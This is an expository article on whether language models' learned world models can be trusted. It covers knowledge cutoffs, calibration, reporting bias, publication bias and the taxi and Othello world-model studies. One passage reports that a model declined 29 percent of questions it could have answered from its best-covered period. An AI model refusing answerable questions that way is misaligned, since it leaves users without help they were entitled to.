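# Can an AI's learned model of the world be trusted? Incomplete human data, inherited error and the limits of self-correction

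## What a learned model of the world is and what trusting it means

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. Nearly all of a model's information about rivers, medicines or street corners comes from its training record, which consists of what people wrote about them and the images and measurements people chose to keep. People ask the system about the world and act on its answers, so it matters how well what the model has learned matches the world, and whether the system could find its errors on its own.

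### Learning by predicting text

Developers call the first and longest stage of training pretraining. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far (the context), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then checks which token really came next and charges a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(next token | context)

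With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. After each batch of text, the procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the amount of training text for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens.

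Knowledge of the world lowers the penalty even though the formula contains no term for the world. Suppose a model learns from thousands of written directions that residents of a small town have sent to visitors. One of them begins, "From the station go north on Mill Street, cross the canal, and turn left at the". A model that encodes only grammar must spread its probability over every noun that could follow, while one that also somehow encodes what stands on that corner can put most of it on "bakery" and incur a smaller penalty. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that when a text describes a situation, an action and then the result, predicting the next token amounts to predicting what the action does.

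The loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the text. Suppose the water in the town is a river, but 70 percent of residents write "canal" and 30 percent write "river". A model that predicts the two words in those proportions has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that puts 99 percent on "river", the correct word, has an average loss of 3.23. Unless the context helps distinguish the writers who get it right, pretraining pushes the more accurate model back toward the common mistake.

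Pretraining produces a program that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. With human feedback, the scores come from people who compare answers and mark the better one, or from a second model trained to predict their choices. Anthropic lists such preference data among the training material for Opus 5. With checkable rewards, a program does the scoring, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. OpenAI says its reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. Both methods change which answers the model gives, but neither checks them by observing the world directly. Raters rely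 on what they know or can look up, and a test suite checks only the code.

### World models and beliefs

A world model is whatever inside a system represents how the world is and how it changes, and so drives its predictions. Usage varies. In *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) require a representation that lets a system simulate future states and the consequences of its own actions. They warn that convincing output is poor evidence of a world model, since a generated video can look perfect even when it shows a glass shattering before it hits the floor. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only a representation of the world's present state, but they define it more exactly.

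In their scheme, an observation process α turns the world W into data X. The network turns X into internal activity Z, and Z into an output. Z contains a world model if a simple function of Z recovers a simplified description of W. Because that condition is easy to meet by accident, they add others. The description must be easier to recover from Z than from the raw data or from the output that the task demands. For the world model to explain what the network does, changing the representation must also change the output.

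Li and colleagues use the example of a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. Radford's team found a single unit in the network that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network was not trained to detect this, but doing so helps with prediction because pleased and angry customers write different things. When the researchers fixed the unit at one value, the network wrote favorable reviews, and at another, hostile ones. By contrast, a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions from a complete lookup table makes no errors but has no model of the game. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems such as chatbots, each used for some subjects and absent for others.

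A belief is smaller than a world model. It is a claim that a system asserts, uses in related tasks and keeps when challenged. Using the word does not assume that the system is conscious. *Are language models rational?* (2024) separates beliefs from other representations on the grounds that a belief is defective if it is not true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies facts that researchers implant in models, instead examines how widely a model applies a claim in other tasks, how well the claim survives scrutiny, and what the model's internal activity looks like.

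Whether the word "belief" fits a language model is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. If a model holds something like a belief about a case, a single number between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. For the most capable models, it very nearly did. A number inferred from some of the answers ranked the others correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and simply asking the model for a probability recovered over 90 percent of that predictive power. Weak models were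 far less coherent and often chose differently when the same choice was presented as a bet.

This result has two limitations. First, in the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined on this point, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case depended on the reasoning the model happened to generate first, so a stated belief can reflect one conversation as much as the model itself. Second, the test measures only coherence, so a model could pass it while being wrong about every patient.

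### Where the map can go wrong

Suppose the model that learned from the town's directions now runs in a phone app and gives a driver a bad route. Any of three things may have happened.

The directions may never have described the town properly. People write down the routes that others ask for, so the record has many routes to the station and the hospital but nothing on the lane behind the bus depot. Because of this gap between the world and the record, a model could reproduce every sentence in the record and still omit the lane.

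Perhaps the directions were good enough, but training produced the wrong map from them. Together, the recorded trips show that Canal Street passes under High Street with no way up, but the model has a junction there because a junction fits almost all of the trips equally well. This is the gap between the record and the model, and excellent predictions can hide it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes that gave a valid next turn nearly every time, even though the street map implied by their output was full of streets that cannot exist.

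Or perhaps the record and the model were both right, but the council has since made the bridge one-way. This is the gap between the world as recorded and the world where the model is used. It usually appears because the world changes over time, but using the app in the next town would also create it.

Each of these failures fits into Li and colleagues' scheme. The missing lane was lost in the observation process α, the false junction arose inside the network, and the one-way bridge is a change in W that came after α. These failures need different remedies. Someone with only the old directions could find the false junction by checking the map against the trips, but rereading the directions would not reveal the one-way bridge. The lane is harder to classify because a stray remark about where the buses turn around might reveal it, but the directions might contain no such remark.

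### The knowledge cutoff

Developers state a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for the company's most capable public model. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a model stores facts as they stood at its cutoff. In the paper's example, a Llama 2 model with a cutoff of September 2022 was asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024 and named Wolf, although Shapiro was governor by then.

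A single cutoff date for a model's knowledge is a simplification. *Dated Data* (2024) found that the effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia could be far from the reported one, partly because new web crawls include many old pages. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimated cutoffs from models' answers to questions about 200 financial facts from each month, looking for the month in which accuracy settled at a lower level. For GPT-6 Astra that was June 2026, close to the stated date. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was February 2025, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Anthropic also gives February 2025 as the limit of that model's reliable knowledge, although the model's training data run to July.

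When asked for the earnings per share of 50 large American companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 87 percent of the time for results published before its recall began to decline and 31 percent for results published after the decline had bottomed out. An older model, included to check whether the questions had become harder, lost 9 points. The researchers also had Sol forecast the same earnings from documents that predated the quarter, and its errors grew no more than the older model's, to within statistical noise. So the figures Sol could recite on request had no measurable effect on its forecasts. If a belief has to affect related tasks, these figures hardly count as beliefs, though asking for a forecast may itself discourage recitation.

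In medicine, the decline in accuracy is more gradual. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 721 questions about points where a newer clinical guideline differs from an older one. GPT-5, a model from 2025, chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time and the superseded one 15 percent. Across models, accuracy was steadily lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp fall at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidelines appear less often in the training text than old ones, which have been cited for years. If so, two of the gaps occur together here: the last few years before a cutoff are the most thinly recorded, and the stated date makes a model look more current than it is.

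### What it would mean to trust the map

In the weakest sense, trusting the app means expecting it to get the usual routes right. Most tests measure this kind of accuracy, using questions much like those in the record. Such accuracy is useful, but the app can have it despite the missing lane, the false junction and the one-way bridge.

A more demanding kind of trust concerns new questions, such as a detour around roadworks or a starting point that no resident ever wrote from. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe that disputes about world models are often about whether good performance could carry over to inputs unlike those in the test. A table of memorized routes and a correct map score the same on the routes in the table, but the map still works when a street is closed.

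Trust also depends on whether a system indicates when it is likely to be wrong. A navigation app that fails on one route in ten and flags the doubtful ones may serve a driver better than an app that fails on one in twenty with no warning. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Models from 2024 and 2025 did unevenly on this. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested many of them on news events with known dates. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave its own training cutoff as September 2021. OpenAI's figure was July 2024, and the test found a drop in accuracy at September 2023. On questions about events after that drop, the model declined to answer only 32 percent and got most of the rest wrong.

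Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of questions past its own boundary, which looks much better, but it also declined 29 percent of those from the period it covered best. Developers can also train a model to refuse anything after a given date, whether or not it has learned the answer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) separates refusing from lacking the answer by comparing, over 2,226 facts, how often a model claims to know with how often it answers correctly. A model can claim to know more often than it answers correctly, or less often.

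Refusals do not help when nothing in a question suggests that its answer can change over time. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model applied outdated American standards and expressed no doubt. However, that level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, some months after the model's probable cutoff.

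A system could earn some of these kinds of trust by reasoning about its record for as long as it likes, without looking at the world again. The app could compare its map with the old directions and remove the false junction, which would make it more accurate on detours. It could not learn about the one-way bridge this way, but it could lower its confidence because its directions stop in April and councils alter streets. A system might therefore be able to estimate roughly how wrong it is without being able to locate its errors. How much it can achieve by reasoning alone depends on what the record left out and what the system learned from the rest. It may also depend on how well the system reasons, and some expect the limits to be different for a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

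## How human records select and distort the world

The residents who wrote directions left out the lane behind the bus depot, though they neither lied nor made a mistake. Most training records have similar omissions before any model learns from them.

### How often things happen and how often people write about them

The number of times an event appears in text depends on two quantities:

frequency in text ∝ frequency in the world × probability of being reported

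Suppose a common event happens 1,000 times and people write about one occurrence in 1,000, while a rare event happens 10 times and people write about half of the occurrences. The text then mentions the common event once and the rare one five times. A reader who trusts these counts will think the rare event is five times as frequent, when the common one is a hundred times as frequent. The reader's estimate of their relative frequency is off by a factor of 500, the ratio of the two reporting rates (0.5 to 0.001).

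More text of the same kind does not correct the ratio. A thousand times as much would contain about 1,000 mentions of the first event and 5,000 of the second, which would make the reader more confident in the same wrong ratio. Dividing each count by its reporting rate would correct it, since 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 and 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10, but the text doesn't include those rates. The same counts of 1 and 5 could also come from a world where people report both events at the same rate and the second is five times as frequent. Putting bounds on the true ratio requires assumptions beyond the counts, and these are only sometimes enough.

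In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They used counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time".

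Breathing is obviously more common than murder, but road and air accidents make a more useful comparison because official figures exist for them. The table lists American crashes in 2006 alongside mentions in the web text, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
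| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the mentions also cover other years, other countries and presumably some films. Still, it suggests that a plane crash gets thousands of times as much text as a car crash. This estimate depends on transport statistics, which officials compile whether or not a crash is newsworthy.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. The first, described by the philosopher Paul Grice, is that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. The second is that people write about what interests them. Reports of a forest fire give the number of houses burned and people killed, but rarely the number of chipmunks killed. Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project to build a database of common sense by hand, recalled that Cyc once inferred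 that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its database from that period was.

### The color of a banana

Color is a convenient test of whether models inherit this bias, because people seldom mention an object's usual color and researchers can easily check it. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" occurs more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colors. They then had 14 text-only models, all small by later standards, fill in the color in sentences such as "Most bananas are ...".

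People mention an object's color less often when it is obvious. A color word came before the object's name in 5.6 percent of mentions of things with one typical color, such as carrots, and in 20 percent of mentions of things that come in any color, such as shirts. For the single-color objects, the models' color rankings had an average correlation of 0.40 with the workers' ratings and 0.63 with the counts in books, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figures for other objects were almost the same, so they only weakly support the idea that models do worst on what is too obvious to say. But the models clearly followed the text more closely than the world, and Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits text-only training.

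Results from larger models soon contradicted that conclusion for color. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger text models on the same objects. Its baseline, the color that most often precedes an object's name in books, was right for 44 percent of the single-color objects, and the best of the earlier small models did no better. After seeing five worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 was right for 82 percent and Google's PaLM for 81 percent. Across all 521 objects, PaLM scored 65 percent, against 36 for the baseline.

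PaLM's results also depended on the prompt. On single-color objects with no worked examples, its accuracy was only 53 percent, and its rankings correlated more with the book counts (0.66) than with human judgment (0.42). With five examples, the same model's rankings correlated more with human judgment (0.63) than with the book counts (0.57). The examples probably made it clear that the question was about real bananas, whereas the prompt without them drew an answer closer to what people usually write.

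So a model can learn facts from text that the text underreports. The formula describes simple counts, but a large model can use other evidence too. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer passages may state the usual color, or that words like "most" may separate typical colors from unusual ones. Gordon and Van Durme had already listed similar indirect evidence. For example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "the tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them.

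How likely an event is seems harder to learn from text than whether it is possible. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared the probabilities that five models gave to pairs of nearly identical sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to possible events, such as "The teacher bought the laptop", than to impossible ones, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". They less consistently favoured likely events, such as "The nanny tutored the boy", over unlikely but possible ones, such as "The boy tutored the nanny". Reporting bias would produce this pattern, since people hardly ever write about impossible events but like to report unlikely ones. However, Kauf and colleagues mention reporting bias only as a complication, and they found that surface features of the sentences also affected the scores.

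A photograph of a banana shows its color whether or not the photographer thought it worth mentioning. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested how much of this color information remains in image encoders, the programs that turn a picture into numbers for a larger model to use. They converted pictures of 708 kinds of object to gray, trained a simple classifier to read each object's usual color from the encoder's internal activity, and tested it on kinds of object that were not in its training data. With the encoder DINOv2, the classifier was right for 42 percent of objects at the smallest model size and 48 percent at the largest. Always guessing the most common color would have scored 14 percent. The result is modest, and a classifier's success does not prove that a full system uses the information, but DINOv2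 was trained on images without captions, so any color information it holds came from the images themselves.

### What captions leave out

Many systems that handle both pictures and language learn to connect the two from captions, which people write for other people. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium mentions the game, not the number of spectators. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that captions therefore leave out four kinds of information: where things are in relation to each other, how many there are, what comes before or after, and what is absent. They estimate that 1.7 percent of captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images, give a usable count, and that 0.2 percent or less contain each of the other three kinds.

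The OpenCLIP models trained on this collection did poorly on what its captions left out. On questions about position with four possible answers, they scored between 26 and 31 percent, barely above chance. On negation they scored about 12 percent, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size and amount of training. More computation did not improve results on position or time, but it helped very slightly with negation and somewhat with counting.

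The color studies are a reason for caution here, since small models also made no progress on color, but much larger ones did. Kamath and colleagues respond that color is easier to learn because it looks similar across objects. A model can learn "black" from black shoes and apply it to a black horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" have almost nothing visible in common. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that the other cases will stay hard. Kamath and colleagues concede that their trend lines might not hold at much larger scales.

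The most capable systems tested, from 2024, already did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 98 percent on position, 97 percent on before and after, and 65 percent on negation, where people scored 100. The developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better captions and how much from scale or other changes in training.

The stronger evidence for reporting bias comes from an experiment on caption writers. Kamath and colleagues gave the same 100 photographs to different groups of paid annotators. Under widely used standard instructions, 2 of the 100 captions said what was absent and 2 said what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these details, 52 and 44 did. The annotators could have supplied the information under the standard instructions but had no reason to. In terms of the formula, asking for such details raises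 the reporting rate when the captions are written. Further training on data rich in counts raised one model's counting score from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 percent.

An OpenCLIP model trained with captions translated from other languages did worse on position, counting and time than its English-only counterpart, and only slightly better on negation. Kamath and colleagues take this to mean that speakers of all languages leave out the same things. But they also cite research in which people from different cultures described different features of the same picture, so data that leaves out a language may also leave out some observations.

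### Three kinds of missing data

The harm from missing data depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians classify these reasons using a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s.

Data are missing completely at random when every item had the same chance of being lost, whatever it contained. Suppose a burst pipe ruins one shelf of a town's death registers, and the clerks had shelved the volumes in no particular order. A historian can still estimate the average age at death from the surviving volumes, with less precision but without bias. Real losses are rarely this random. If a war destroys the capital's archive but spares those in the villages, the surviving registers no longer represent the whole country.

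Data are missing at random, as distinct from missing completely at random, when the chance of being missing depends only on facts the record still shows. Languages with little digital text can be an example. Suppose two languages have equally many speakers, and 40 percent of households in the first and 80 percent in the second cook over wood. The web holds 990 descriptions of household life in the first language and 10 in the second. Pooling them gives 40.4 percent, although the true figure is 60. Because each text shows its language, an analyst can weight the two languages equally and recover a figure of about 60 percent, but half of that estimate depends on only ten texts.

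The correction works only if those ten texts are typical of the second language's speakers. If the people who write online mostly live in cities and cook with gas, reweighting amplifies an unrepresentative sample. If a language has no digital text, reweighting is impossible. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the vast majority of accessible scientific literature is in English. A developer can train more heavily on other languages, but this only repeats the studies that their speakers managed to put online.

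Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything the record shows. Unpublished null results, in which a study finds no effect, are the standard example. Suppose many laboratories measure the same effect, their estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1, and journals print only estimates above 1.96, a common threshold for statistical significance. If the true effect is 5, the printed estimates average 5.0. If the true effect is 1, they average 2.5, and if there is no effect, they average 2.3. Someone who knew the journals' rule could estimate the true effect from the spread of the printed results, but to someone who didn't, a small effect would look much like no effect.

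Sometimes a second record can supply the missing reporting rate. *Identifying civilians killed by police with distantly supervised entity-event extraction* (2017) describes an American government study that added press reports to police records and found twice as many deaths as earlier official analyses. Two lists can also be used to estimate how many deaths are missing from both. Suppose the police list 600 deaths, the press lists 800, and 400 are on both. The press caught two thirds of the deaths that the police recorded. If it caught two thirds of all deaths, there were 1,200, and 200 of them are on neither list. This assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a death's chance of being on the other. If reporters tend to miss the same deaths that the police leave out, the true number is higher.

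### Publication bias and what models say about science

Researchers call the loss of null results publication bias, or the file drawer problem. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Annie Franco and colleagues that covered a known set of social science experiments, including unpublished ones. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Most of the selection therefore seems to happen when researchers decide whether to write up their results, before any editor could reject the paper.

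Chauhan proposes a measure called the null result gap: the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true. For psychology, he puts the first share at 92 percent and the second at 36 percent, which is the share of 100 published studies whose results held up when other teams repeated them. The gap is then 0.56. Chauhan offers this as an order of magnitude, and it can't be much more precise, because a failed repetition does not prove a hypothesis false. He also estimates that an automated research system could more than double the distortion as it searches, summarizes and evaluates the literature, but he chose the estimate's three multipliers himself and did not measure them in any such system.

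*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of whether models reproduce the bias. The researchers extracted the scientific puzzle and background from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses without seeing the ones in the preprints. A classifier picked out null hypotheses, which explicitly claim that there is no effect, difference or relationship. Human authors seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model, including two research agents that could search the web, proposed them even less often.

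Bao and colleagues offer publication bias as the simplest explanation, because null findings are rare in the literature and models make rare patterns even rarer. That is a reasonable guess, but there are other possible explanations. The human researchers wrote up their hypotheses knowing how their studies had turned out, while the models did not see those results. Human feedback may also play a part, since raters may not favor hypotheses that predict no effect. Separating these causes would require comparing models that differ only in how many null results they learned from.

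*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarizes work by Cui and colleagues, who ran dozens of published psychology experiments on GPT-4, a model from 2023, in place of human participants. GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects. The effects were often larger than in people, and some were significant where the original study had found no significant effect. Training on a literature full of large positive effects might well produce this pattern. However, simulated participants may also vary less than real ones, which would inflate the effects even without publication bias. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), some researchers now recommend using such simulations mainly to rank interventions, because the simulated effects tend to be too large.

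The record may also be getting worse. Bao and colleagues looked for null claims in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers published from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74 percent of abstracts in medicine and 77 percent in social science contained none. The share without null claims had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It then rose in both fields, more so in medicine, where researchers use AI more. Bao and colleagues attribute the rise to language models, but their evidence for this is mostly the timing and the difference between the two fields.

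### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some events are never reported, so they get zero mentions however often they happen. Dividing mentions by the reporting rate can't recover their true frequency, because the rate is zero.

Some of these facts are too basic to state. Gordon and Van Durme give as examples that an object cannot be in two places at once and that people cannot walk through walls. Children learn these facts by handling objects, often before they can talk, and adults have no reason to mention them to each other. But writers of stories and instructions take them for granted, so text is full of their consequences.

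Failed attempts leave far less of a record. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that even successful papers omit most of the process: the odd result that started the inquiry, the explanations researchers tried and dropped, and the follow-up experiments that ruled them out. Bao and colleagues add that the literature also lacks rejected grant proposals, abandoned notebooks and the dead ends that laboratory researchers share by word of mouth. Both papers conclude that training on more of the same literature will not fill the gap. *Agentic AI Scientists* also cites a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. This could be due to the missing record of failures or to a weakness in reasoning.

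Failed experiments are easier to describe than the feel of a tool in the hand, and people leave them out of the record mainly because writing them up takes time and earns little credit. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures unpublished made sense when finding someone else's failed experiment took more effort than repeating it, and that language models have reversed this by making such reports easy to search. It cites a 2025 paper in *Science Advances* reporting that negative chemical data improved language models' predictions of reaction outcomes.

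## Accurate predictions from a wrong model

A model can go wrong even when all its training data is true, as the phone app did with its false junction. To study such errors, researchers train small networks from scratch on worlds whose rules they fully know, such as a board game or a street grid. They can then compare what a network has learned with the truth, which nobody can do for what a chatbot has learned about medicine or politics.

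### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players place disks on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's disks. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, now called Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The moves it predicted were almost always legal. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program that reads a network's internal activity, and it accurately identified what was on each square. When they edited the activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later included this kind of effect on the output in their definition of a world model.

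The network's representation of the board may be less tidy than these results suggest. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors argued in *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) that the network works out the board with many separate rules of thumb, each covering certain situations, rather than one general procedure. Still, by learning to predict moves, the network had developed real structure that nobody built into it. It is harder to tell how much structure a network has learned.

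### Why legal moves prove little

The most obvious test is whether the network's next step is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect 4 to show how a high score on this test can mean nothing. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column has no room left. Suppose each column holds 1,000 disks, and a program picks columns at random without looking at the game. A column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of positions with no full column is

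(1,000 / 1,001)⁷ ≈ 99.3 percent

In all of those positions the program cannot make an illegal move, so it scores above 99 percent with no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that predicts the next step correctly in every possible position has learned the whole structure. But a network can be nearly right about next steps and very far from the right structure, because two quite different positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns. John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the 1950s that in a world with a limited number of states and no duplicates, any two states differ in at least one sequence of moves that is allowed from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long. A better test therefore has to check whole sequences of moves.

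Two drivers who reach the same corner by different roads and are heading for the same place have the same routes open to them. The compression test samples two such rides, takes 30 ways of finishing the trip that the network allows after the first, and checks whether the network also allows them after the second. The network "allows" a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1 percent. The pair fails if even one of the 30 is not allowed after the second ride.

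The distinction test uses rides that end in different states, so some continuations are possible after one ride but not the other. Its recall score is the share of these continuations that the network also treats differently. The random Connect 4 program shows why both tests are necessary. It treats all positions alike, so it would pass every compression test but score zero on distinction.

### What efficient routes leave out

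For the taxi experiment, Vafa and colleagues took real pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence lists the start, the destination and the compass direction of each step. They trained one network only on the shortest routes. For a second, they randomly altered the length of each street to imitate traffic, then used the routes that were shortest under the altered lengths. They trained a third on random walks through the city.

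On new trips, all three networks gave valid routes at least 96 percent of the time, and the first network's route was the shortest in 97 percent of cases. Probes could identify the current intersection from each network's activity more than 90 percent of the time. Results on the other tests were less favorable. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen street with another legal one, always leaving a valid way to the destination.

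| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns overruled | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fall to 69 percent suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to ruin a route. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so overruling 1 percent of turns would affect roughly one ride in three, and about that many rides failed.

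Vafa and colleagues rebuilt one street map from the random-walk network's routes and another from correct routes with errors added at the same rate. The second map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just occasional random departures from a correct map.

Random walks are inefficient routes, but the network trained on them learned the streets far better than those trained on efficient driving. It also had the most training data, with 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for the shortest routes. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic network had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route network and many more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), yet did no better.

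A more likely reason is that a shortest route never includes a pointless turn. In a record of such routes, a real street that leads the wrong way looks the same as a street that does not exist, because nobody drives down either. The record has this gap even though the rides were written down in full, because competent drivers avoid most of the situations that the city allows. Records of skilled surgeons or pilots should have similar gaps, since they contain few serious mistakes and so little about their consequences.

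Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on randomly generated ones. The championship version scored 0.00 on compression, and the random version scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of each model's moves with other legal ones, the championship version completed only 5 percent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 percent for the random version.

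The shortest-route network was trained to predict the routes of efficient drivers, not to map the streets. That excuses some of its failures on the distinction test, but not those on the compression test. The best route from a corner does not depend on how the driver got there, so a good model of efficient drivers would also treat the two rides alike.

Later papers suggest that the exact scores depend partly on how the networks were trained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained its taxi networks on six passes through the data, because performance had generally not leveled off after the original study's single pass. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a network to predict several tokens at once improved compression on the shortest routes.

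*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines why a taxi network fails the compression test. The network's score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 as the destination got farther away. Yet in 99.8 percent of cases, researchers could still read the correct corner, where the two rides met, from the network's activity. The paper attributes the poor scores partly to the network losing track of its position on long and unusual rides. A network with a low compression score may therefore still have a usable map, but lose its place on it when a ride, such as one with a detour, stops resembling the training data.

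### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law gives the same orbits, but it also covers things that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as tides and falling apples.

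Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its error 100 steps ahead was roughly a thousandth of the error from repeating the planet's last known position.

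To see what lay behind these predictions, the researchers measured the network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern it favors when the data allow several. Their inductive bias probe (a procedure, unlike the small programs that read a network's activity) has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses and their relative positions and velocities. For an Othello game, it is the board.
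2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and work it out for 100 examples. In Othello, a coin toss assigns 0 or 1 to each board.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on those examples.
4. Have this copy predict the quantity for other inputs.
5. Repeat this for 100 invented quantities, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Step 4 has no single right answer, because 100 coin tosses don't determine the next one. But if the network has learned the board, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and often different answers for games that reach different positions. Orbital states vary continuously, so for orbits the researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple program that receives the true state.

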